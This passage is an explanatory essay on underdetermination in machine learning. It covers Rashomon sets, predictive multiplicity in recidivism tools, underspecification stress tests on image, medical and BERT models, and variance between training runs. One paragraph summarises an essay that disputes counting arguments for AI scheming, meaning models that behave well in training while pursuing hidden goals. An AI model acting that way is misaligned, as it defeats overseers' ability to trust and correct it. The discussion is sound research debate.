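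If noise brightens one of the edge pixels in a test image, the best single fit's prediction doesn't change, but each network in the Bayesian average multiplies the pixel's brightness by a random weight. In a linear model these random effects would cancel. For example, the Bayesian's prices for the (2,1) house vary, but they average 3, the same as the best single fit's price. Networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, so the effects don't cancel. If such a unit receives only a pixel of brightness c times a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution, its input averages zero but its output averages about 0.4c.

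The loss of accuracy can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, averaging beat the single fit by more than five percentage points on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated versions it scored 44% and the single fit scored 69%. To check the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least made averaging less accurate but hardly affected the single fit, while noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation reduced the accuracy of both about equally. This is good evidence that the unconstrained weights cause much of the loss.

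A prior that keeps the weights small in the low-variation directions helped with noise, raising one network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with brightness and fog, which shift the average pixel value, so Izmailov and colleagues needed a second prior for those. Their experiments used fairly small networks because accurate sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation.

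The single fit did well here because the unfamiliar direction it ignored contained only noise. Ignoring the edge pixels would have hurt its predictions if they had held useful information in the new images. Weight decay was only part of the reason for its success. Without weight decay, weights on the dead pixels stay at their starting values, but networks trained this way were still fairly robust because modellers usually start with small weights. When Izmailov and colleagues used larger starting weights, accuracy fell on most kinds of corrupted image.

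### Equal test error, different mistakes

Models from different seeds often score the same on ordinary tests, but the null space can still leave large differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues analysed such a case in a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second layer, and when there are more hidden units than examples, it picks the minimum-norm exact fit. In their setup, the correct answer is a simple linear function of the input.

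Two such models with different random first layers have practically the same test error when the model and the dataset are large. Their individual errors, however, are almost uncorrelated. If h1 and h2 are the two models' errors on an input, the average squared disagreement is the average of

(h1 − h2)² = h1² + h2² − 2·h1·h2.

If the two models made identical errors, their squared disagreement would be zero. If their errors are uncorrelated, the product of the errors averages out, and the squared disagreement is twice the squared error of either model. In the analysis, the ratio of squared disagreement to squared error was close to two for a wide range of network sizes, but it was small when the network had few units relative to the data.

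D'Amour and colleagues then added the same vector, much shorter than the inputs, to every test input. It was perpendicular to the coefficients of the true function, so the correct answers did not change. Each trained model's random first layer gives it some slope in such irrelevant directions, and they pointed the vector along one model's irrelevant slope. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of an independently drawn model barely rose because its irrelevant slope pointed elsewhere. Simulations with inputs of 80 numbers matched the theory.

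An accidental shift would be unlikely to align so closely with the weak direction, since finding that direction requires access to the model. But the result does show that using the same rule to choose among exact fits isn't enough to make models agree. Every model in the analysis used the minimum-norm fit, and the models still went wrong in different places because their frozen random weights differed.

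### Parameters and functions

Counting free directions in parameter space exaggerates the problem if many of them don't change the model's outputs. In y = a·b·x, the parameter settings with ab = 1 form a curve, but they all give the same function, y = x. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, have the same redundancy on a large scale. Doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for all inputs.

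Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, distinguish the number of parameters in such a network from the number of independent ways in which small changes to those parameters can alter the function it computes. The second number is always smaller, and it varies from one parameter setting to another. Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, note that this redundancy in the parameters remains largely unexplored for networks with more than one hidden layer.

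Parameter count is also a poor guide to what a network can learn. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) concludes that we can't tell from this count how many examples a network can fit, or even where overparameterisation begins, because both depend on the training routine and the data. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured an effective dimension that fell as networks became wider or deeper.

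The row-space test remains valid despite this criticism. A direction that leaves the whole function unchanged also leaves the prediction at the new input unchanged, so the test doesn't treat that direction as making the prediction uncertain. But we can't infer from a network's 500,000 free directions that the training data leave its predictions largely undetermined.

A deeper objection is that training may favour some functions so strongly that the others hardly matter in practice. For example, the weights (7000, −6998) fit the two house sales perfectly and price the (2,1) house at about $700 million, but training from sensible initial weights would not lead there.

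*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference for simple functions in a setting small enough to count the alternatives. The networks learned functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs. After training on 64 of these inputs, a network could still fit the data with any of 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹). A learner that picked among these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better when the true function was simple, because random weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Drawing the random weights from a wider distribution weakened this preference and made the networks' predictions worse.

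*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against predicting a network's behaviour by counting the functions that fit its training data. More of these functions fail on new inputs than succeed, so a simple count would predict that large networks nearly always fail on new inputs, which they don't. The essay makes the same objection to arguments that future AI systems will probably scheme, meaning they will behave well in training while pursuing hidden goals. It says that nearly all of these arguments depend on treating the possible outcomes as equally likely.

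The objection is valid against any estimate of a prediction's probability based on counting the functions that fit the training data, but it doesn't show that training leaves only one answer. When Mingard and colleagues trained the same network from 1,000 random starts, they got many different functions that all agreed on the 64 training inputs.

### Architecture or optimiser

Researchers disagree about why training favours some fits over others. According to the volume hypothesis, the preference comes mostly from the architecture, because among all the weights that fit the data, those that predict well on new inputs occupy a far larger volume. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would probably find one that predicts well. The rival view is that gradient descent is biased towards fits that predict unusually well. The dispute matters for underdetermination because a learning specification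 usually includes the architecture but often omits the optimiser and starting weights.

The obvious experiment is to draw weights at random until some fit the training data, then compare the resulting networks with those trained by gradient descent. This is feasible only for tiny problems. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates that the chance of drawing weights that match the behaviour of a 31-million-parameter language model, within a small tolerance, is about the same as the chance of picking one particular atom out of the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

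Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used very small training sets to compare networks trained by gradient descent with randomly sampled networks that also fit the data. They found that wider networks predict better because of gradient descent, not the architecture. Deeper networks predicted worse with both methods, which they attribute to the architecture.

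Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) come closest to this question in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, because they measured error only in directions outside the span of the training inputs. Their task was to recover a table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries, using a model that multiplies several weight matrices together. In one experiment the table had 25 entries and the model saw 15 sums, which left ten directions undetermined. The true table had a simple structure, with every row a multiple of the same row.

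As the matrices get wider, random weights that fit the 15 known sums provably become no better at predicting the ten combinations left open than random weights chosen without looking at the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so matching 15 combinations of them gives no information about the other ten. Gradient descent from small weights did well at every width in the cases that the theory covers. Random fits improved with depth and came to match the true table too, because multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a table whose rows are nearly multiples of one another. This improvement depends on the true table having the same structure.

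Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) offer a partial reconciliation in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data, without having to find one by chance. Their networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy on handwritten digits.

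| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The optimiser mattered most when data were scarce. In the other networks and on a second dataset, the gap generally narrowed as the amount of data grew, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the optimiser both contribute, and that how much each contributes depends on the amount of data. It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and much larger training sets.

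Even if these experiments fully confirmed the volume hypothesis, they would leave individual predictions open, because they compare average accuracy. Two networks that each classify 88.5% of the test images correctly can disagree on as many as 23% of them if they make their mistakes on different images.

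## Setting the tolerance and searching for equally good models that disagree

To show that a prediction is underdetermined, we need to find another model that does equally well and gives a different answer. Before searching, someone has to choose a class of models, a reference model, a loss, the data on which to compute it, and a tolerance ε, the largest increase in loss that still counts as equally good. The set of equally good models, or Rashomon set, is then

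R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε},

where H is the model class, L(h) is the loss of model h on the chosen data, and h₀ is the reference model.

For the two original house sales, the loss is 5·(w1 + w2 − 2)², and the weights (1, 1) can serve as the reference. A tolerance of 0.05 allows w1 + w2 to range from 1.9 to 2.1, so the predicted price of the (10,10) house can range from 19 to 21. A tolerance of 0.2 widens that price range to 18–22. The predicted price of the (2,1) house can be any number, even at zero tolerance. A large tolerance produces some disagreement about every house, so disagreement is better evidence of underdetermination when it appears at a small tolerance.

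### The reference model, the loss and the data

The reference is usually the best model in the class. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), a study of yes/no predictions, used a reference with the lowest possible training error, so that a poor reference could not explain the disagreements. If the best model is unknown, modellers use the best one they have found. Its loss may be higher than the true minimum, which would let more models into the set.

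The choice of loss also affects which models count as equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that measured disagreement changed considerably depending on whether the competing models had near-best loss, calibration error or AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. This tolerance can be loose when the best AUC is close to 1. On one dataset the best AUC was 0.9946, so the cut-off was about 0.945, and a model at the cut-off ranks about ten times as many pairs wrongly as the best model.

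The set of equally good models also depends on which data we use to measure loss. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the empirical set, which uses the loss on the available data, from the true set, which uses the expected loss on new cases. The two losses may be close for simple models, but a large network can fit every training example and still predict badly on new cases. A set based on training loss may therefore include networks that nobody would use. Using held-out loss excludes them, and Apicella and colleagues did this for their pools of 100 networks. But the held-out examples then help to choose the models, as the (3,1) house did earlier, so the set no longer shows what the training data alone leave undetermined.

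### How large the tolerance should be

According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set*, a typical tolerance is a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, since a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new cases.

The right tolerance therefore depends on how precisely the data measure performance. If a model is correct 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 test cases, but only 0.3 points on 10,000. A tolerance of one point is well within the noise in the first case and more than three standard errors in the second.

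Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. They trained 1,000 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. They calculated how far a network's accuracy could fall below the best in its group before the test would find the difference statistically significant. Accuracies within a group differed by as much as 16%, but only two of the 1,000 networks fell below that limit.

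This test is a sensible way to decide which networks a hospital could reasonably have chosen. But two networks can both pass without being equally good, because a small test set may not reveal the difference. With less test data, the tolerance grows and more disagreement appears, even if the training data are the same.

Researchers can also compute the results for every tolerance and see where they change. Marx and colleagues, for example, plot disagreement against ε. For decision trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that generates trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any tolerance.

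### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement within the set in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one equally good model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if any one of those models replaced the reference model.

Suppose three models predict whether five borrowers will repay a loan, and model A is the reference.

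| Borrower | Repaid? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models that disagree with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | B |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Cal | No | No | No | No | None |
| Dee | No | No | No | No | None |
| Eve | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | B and C |

Each model is wrong about one borrower, so all three belong to the set even at zero tolerance. Switching from A to either B or C changes two of the five predictions, so the discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity is 60%, because three of the five borrowers (Ana, Ben and Eve) would get a different prediction from at least one of B and C than they get from A.

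Discrepancy has an upper limit. When two models give different yes/no answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their errors add up to. This gives

discrepancy ≤ 2·(error of the reference) + ε.

In the table, the limit on discrepancy is 2 × 20% + 0 = 40%, which the models reach. Raising the tolerance to 20 percentage points would admit a model that predicts repayment for everyone, since it is wrong only about Cal and Dee. That model disagrees with A about Cal, Dee and Eve, so discrepancy would rise to 60% and ambiguity to 100%. Accurate models can't have a large discrepancy at a small tolerance, but they can have a large ambiguity, because a hundred models could each be wrong about a different 1% of people.

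Marx and colleagues applied these measures to eight US datasets on recidivism, defined here as rearrest or failure to appear in court. One dataset came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. On that dataset, the best linear classifier for rearrest misclassified 32.7% of the people in its training data. Another linear classifier with an error rate at most one percentage point higher could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one such classifier. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

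Ambiguity varied widely between groups. When the task was to predict rearrest for a violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, which extends the measures to predicted probabilities, reports ambiguity for rearrest in general of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. An overall figure can therefore obscure large differences between groups, and the most affected group may differ between tasks.

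### Exact search and sampling

The 44% figure comes from an exact search. For each person, Marx and colleagues looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. If its error is within the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity. Otherwise, no classifier in the set can change the prediction. To find the discrepancy, they searched the set for the classifier that disagrees most often with the reference. They wrote these searches as integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can prove that it has found the best solution, and if it runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower bounds.

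They also tried a simpler method, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights. Among these models, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%. One good model that disagrees is enough to show that a prediction is underdetermined, but failing to find one proves little unless the search covers the whole model class.

For decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes/no questions, a program can sometimes list the whole set. This is difficult because even with 20 yes/no features and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) scores each tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, and rules out many trees at once. Suppose the best tree that starts by asking whether a person is 40 or younger exceeds the allowed score by 12. Changing the cut-off to 41 moves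 only the 41-year-olds to the other branch. If there are fewer than 12 of them, the best tree with the new cut-off must also exceed the limit, so the program can skip it.

With every possible cut-off included, the exact search took 23 minutes on a bike-sharing dataset and about 39 hours on a census dataset. On two larger datasets, it exceeded 100 hours or 128 GB of memory. An approximate version finished one of these in about a minute and the other in about three. In tests on 20 datasets, it found at least 94.5% of the trees that the best completed search found.

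Earlier programs, such as the one in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), require yes/no features, so users usually reduce a feature such as age to a few cut-offs first. Heile and colleagues found that this can hide disagreement between models. As they added cut-offs, more people received conflicting predictions, and this number kept changing after the list of important features had settled.

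Nobody can search all the weights of a large neural network in this way, so researchers train a sample of networks, usually by changing the seed, and keep those within the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues call the result an empirical Rashomon set and warn that it does not approximate the full Rashomon set. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that two small ensembles of the same size, produced by the same training procedure, can have average predictions on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

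### A recidivism study with more agreement

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement than the COMPAS results might suggest. It studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. The data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and the models predicted whether a person would return to prison for a new crime committed within five years of release.

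They trained on the 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended. They left out everyone else released in those later years because five years had not yet passed by the test year, and these people might still reoffend. The test set was the 1,881 releases from 2019.

Singh and Castillo used scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features and compare the total with a threshold. No feature could have negative points, so a worse record could never lower a person's risk score. The researchers first ran a solver from ten seeds to find accurate models. They then searched near each one for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, using tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05. At the smallest tolerance, this produced a pool of 78 models.

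They measured agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two different models drawn at random from the pool make the same prediction for a person:

SC(x) = (pairs of models that agree about x) / (all pairs of models).

The loan example has three pairs of models. All three pairs agree about Cal and Dee, but only one pair agrees about each of the other three applicants, so average self-consistency is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/5 = 0.6.

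The 78 models had an average self-consistency of 91% on the test set. Singh and Castillo also proved a lower limit on self-consistency for models with a given average error. Self-consistency is lowest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over people, as in the loan example. For a large pool with average error e, the limit is close to 1 − 2e(1 − e). The models from the first stage were wrong on about 35% of the test cases. If the 78 models were wrong equally often, their self-consistency could have been as low as 54%, so much of their agreement came from making the same mistakes.

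The 78 models assigned very different numbers of points to the same features, yet all made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the conflicting predictions were for people whose scores were close to the threshold.

The 91% figure makes the disagreement look smaller than ambiguity does. The models did not all agree about roughly 30% of people, so the pool's ambiguity was about 30%, not far below the 44% for COMPAS. If one model out of 78 disagrees with the rest about a person, that person's self-consistency is still 97.4%, but the person counts fully towards ambiguity. Among the affected 30%, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 30% of the time on average, which corresponds to a split of roughly 64 to 14.

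The true ambiguity could also be higher, because the Catalan pool is a sample, while the COMPAS figure comes from an exact search. Nor did the solver prove that its starting models were the best available. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their result describes their training procedure, and that a separate search would be needed for each person to show whether any acceptable model could reverse that person's prediction. They suggest that the rules against negative points and unequal error rates may have increased agreement by excluding models that earlier studies allowed.

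### The number of good models and how much they disagree

A large set of equally good models can contain little disagreement. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues on tabular data, changing the starting weights caused the most disagreement but usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, because it made accuracy vary more.

Ambiguity also depended on the task. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off as the tolerance grew, so a fairly small group of networks already showed most of the disagreement.

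In two of the groups of medical networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained, all 50 networks passed the statistical test. The networks that classified blood cells disagreed on 1.2% of the images, while those that classified breast ultrasounds disagreed on about 50%.

### Swapping near-duplicate genetic variants

We can construct equally good models directly when we know which features can stand in for each other. D'Amour and colleagues did this with polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants. Nearby variants are often inherited together, so one can nearly duplicate another. Researchers commonly cluster such variants and use only one from each cluster.

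Suppose two variants almost always occur together in the training population. A model that adds 0.5 for each copy of the first will then make nearly the same predictions as one that adds 0.5 for each copy of the second. But for a person with two copies of the first and none of the second, the predictions differ by 1. If such people are more common in another population, the two models may perform differently there.

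D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure using data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They found 4,054 relevant genetic variants and grouped them into 129 clusters. They built 1,000 linear models, each using one variant from every cluster along with age, sex and body mass index. One model used the variants chosen by a standard genetics program, and the other 999 used variants picked at random from each cluster. They trained all the models on data from 82,309 British people.

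The models performed about equally well on another 9,662 British people, with the standard choice slightly ahead. On 14,898 people whose genetic profiles lay further from the British average, performance varied far more from model to model, and the standard choice did no better than the rest. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Choosing the best model on British data therefore did almost nothing to help find one that worked well for the other group.

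These results are averages over groups, so they don't show which people's predictions were underdetermined. But if two models have different average errors on the same people, they must disagree about some of them. The result also depends on the model class, since restricting the class to the standard program's variants before training would rule out the other 999 models.

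## Retraining the model and comparing the runs

Deep networks have no known list of interchangeable parts comparable to the near-duplicate genetic variants, so researchers usually find equally good models by training the same network several times. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a test and applied it to image classifiers, medical systems and language models.

### The protocol

The test has four steps:

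1. Train the model several times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, usually the seed.
2. Score each trained model on the ordinary held-out set and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Run stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the held-out set does not check.
4. Check that the stress-test scores vary a lot between runs, that held-out scores do not predict them, and that the differences are systematic.

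For the house model, a stress test would include some (2,1) houses. D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested real systems in several ways. They compared accuracy across groups within the test set, such as patients with different skin types, and tried inputs from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera. They also edited individual inputs, for example by replacing "a man" with "a woman", to see whether the output changed when it should not.

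The checks in the last step rule out other explanations. If the runs with better held-out scores also do better on the stress test, the runs were not equally good to begin with, and the tolerance in the second step was too loose. If the differences would disappear on a fresh sample of test inputs, they are due to chance. A low score that every run shares is not evidence of underspecification, since it may be a structural failure.

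"Nearly equal" also needs a definition. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends choosing in advance a margin small enough to be negligible, then testing whether the difference lies within it. With a margin of 0.5 points, a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference between two models supports treating them as nearly equal. An interval from −0.6 to 0.8 does not, even though it includes zero and so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference.

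### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network called BiT. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained, or pretrained, network further on a particular task.) All the BiT copies began from the same pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and the initial values of the new weights.

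One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial damage such as blur or pixelation to the ordinary test photographs, here at the benchmark's highest level. The other, ObjectNet, has new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy across runs, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
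| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied between runs about 22 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Pretraining on far more data made BiT more accurate on every test, but its scores still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Scores on ordinary images were little help in choosing a run, because their correlation with each ImageNet-C score was weak and could have been zero.

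On ObjectNet the variation was much smaller, so D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to see whether it could be chance. This kind of test shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks for each image among the runs, recalculates every run's accuracy, and compares the resulting spread with the actual one. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet the p-value was 0.002, which means that random shuffling would produce at least as much spread as the real data only about 2 times in 1,000. On ordinary ImageNet the p-value was 0.203, so chance could easily explain the differences.

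Averages can hide disagreement about individual photographs. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Part of this gap comes from the choice of objects, since the runs disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs that show ObjectNet's kinds of object. Difficulty also contributes, because two networks can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. That sum is 48% on ordinary ImageNet, but on ObjectNet each network was wrong about 74% of the time, so the two could have disagreed on every image. The BiT runs, which made fewer errors, disagreed on 6.4% of the ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones.

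### Medical systems

The retinal study compared ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the networks' AUC varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the fifth type, against 3,712 in the standard set, and scores vary more by chance on small samples. D'Amour and colleagues accounted for this with a test that compares the two spreads using their standard errors, which gave a p-value of 0.007.

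They also compared two of the networks' predicted probabilities with how often patients actually had the disease. The networks had nearly identical patterns of error on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on the seed, and tests on the other cameras wouldn't reveal the difference.

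The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks that classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than over the whole test set. To test whether small samples explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again. Chance could explain the variation for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III (2,619 images, p = 0.54) and type V (109 images, p = 0.42). It was a less plausible explanation only for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03). If the four tests were independent, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the result exploratory.

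A third system used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using three types of recurrent network and five seeds for each type. Recurrent networks read a patient's history in order. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. These edits reversed many decisions in each of two networks that differed only by seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

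### Gender and word order in BERT

The language experiments used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its large version has 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task.

One task was to score how similar two sentences are. As a stress test, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated each model's ratings with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. A model whose ratings did not depend on gender would show no correlation. The 100 models had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, although they did almost equally well at the main task.

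On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among systems of entirely different types. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations on this task, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

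An earlier experiment found a more extreme split. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a smaller version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

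The runs were correct on 83.6% to 84.8% of ordinary held-out pairs, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a stress test built to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the runs.

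HANS has only two possible answers, so the best and worst runs must have disagreed on at least 66% of the swapped pairs. These sentences are short, use common words, and would not look unfamiliar to a person. The best run did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so no seed produced a model that had mastered the distinction. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main categories of HANS. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five, so a researcher who had tested only those would have missed the problem.

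D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 100 copies of the large BERT. Ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a run that passes one test may fail another.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a cleaner version of the same choice. It trains networks to classify strings of parentheses using examples that fit two rules. A network can check that the parentheses are properly nested, or just that there are as many opening as closing ones. The string ")(" satisfies only the second rule. On a test made up of such strings, a network that has learned nesting scores 100% and one that counts scores 0%.

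### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues and asked whether the good and bad ones lie near each other in the space of weights. They mixed the weights of two models in different proportions,

θ(α) = α·θA + (1 − α)·θB,

and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss rises between the two models, a barrier separates them.

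The original house model has no barriers, because its exact fits form a straight line. For example, (0.5, 1.5) is halfway between (1, 1) and (0, 2) and also fits. But the formula y = w²·x1 + w·x2 has a barrier. The weights 1 and −1 both fit its single sale, but the weight halfway between them, 0, gives that house a price of 0 instead of 1.

The BERT models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the HANS sentences where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters among models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Models in the middle of one of those clusters moved further into it as training went on, so longer training would not have helped most of the poor ones.

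The clusters differed slightly on ordinary data. The smaller one averaged 83.9% on MNLI and the larger one 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points within each. A strict enough tolerance would have excluded many of the poor models. That weakens the claim that ordinary accuracy contained no warning, although most modellers would not worry about a difference of half a point.

The regions are also separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between good and bad models along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The clusters may be peculiar to BERT, since RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, did better on the same HANS sentences and formed no clear clusters.

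Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference inside the networks by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and testing the hybrid on MNLI. Hybrids of a good and a bad model worked almost normally when the join came early, but their accuracy fell significantly when it came in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Hybrids of two good or two bad models lost almost no accuracy with such a late join. Ordinary MNLI examples were enough to reveal the difference, which helps when no suitable stress test exists.

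### How much of the variation is noise

Two runs can score differently on a test set even if neither would do better on new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argued that most of the variation between runs on ordinary tests is of this kind. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split those images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

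The networks' errors on different test images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were fully independent, 22.0% would classify both correctly, and 21.8% did.

Suppose a test set has 100 cases. Every run gets 80 of them right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. The number of errors then has a variance of 20 × 0.25 = 5, so scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points even though no run is better than any other. If instead half the runs get all of those 20 cases right and the other half get them all wrong, each case is still right in half the runs, but the number of errors is either 0 or 20, with a variance of 100.

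Jordan's method uses this difference. It subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce from the variance actually observed:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of the error rate across runs − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)],

where n is the number of test cases and εᵢ is the share of runs that get case i wrong. In the example with independent errors this gives 5 − 5 = 0. In the other it gives (100 − 5) × 100/99, or about 96, for a real standard deviation of 9.8 points.

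The table applies this to ordinary test data, with standard deviations in percentage points. The two BERT models were each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The last column is calculated from the squares of the other two.

| Model and task | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
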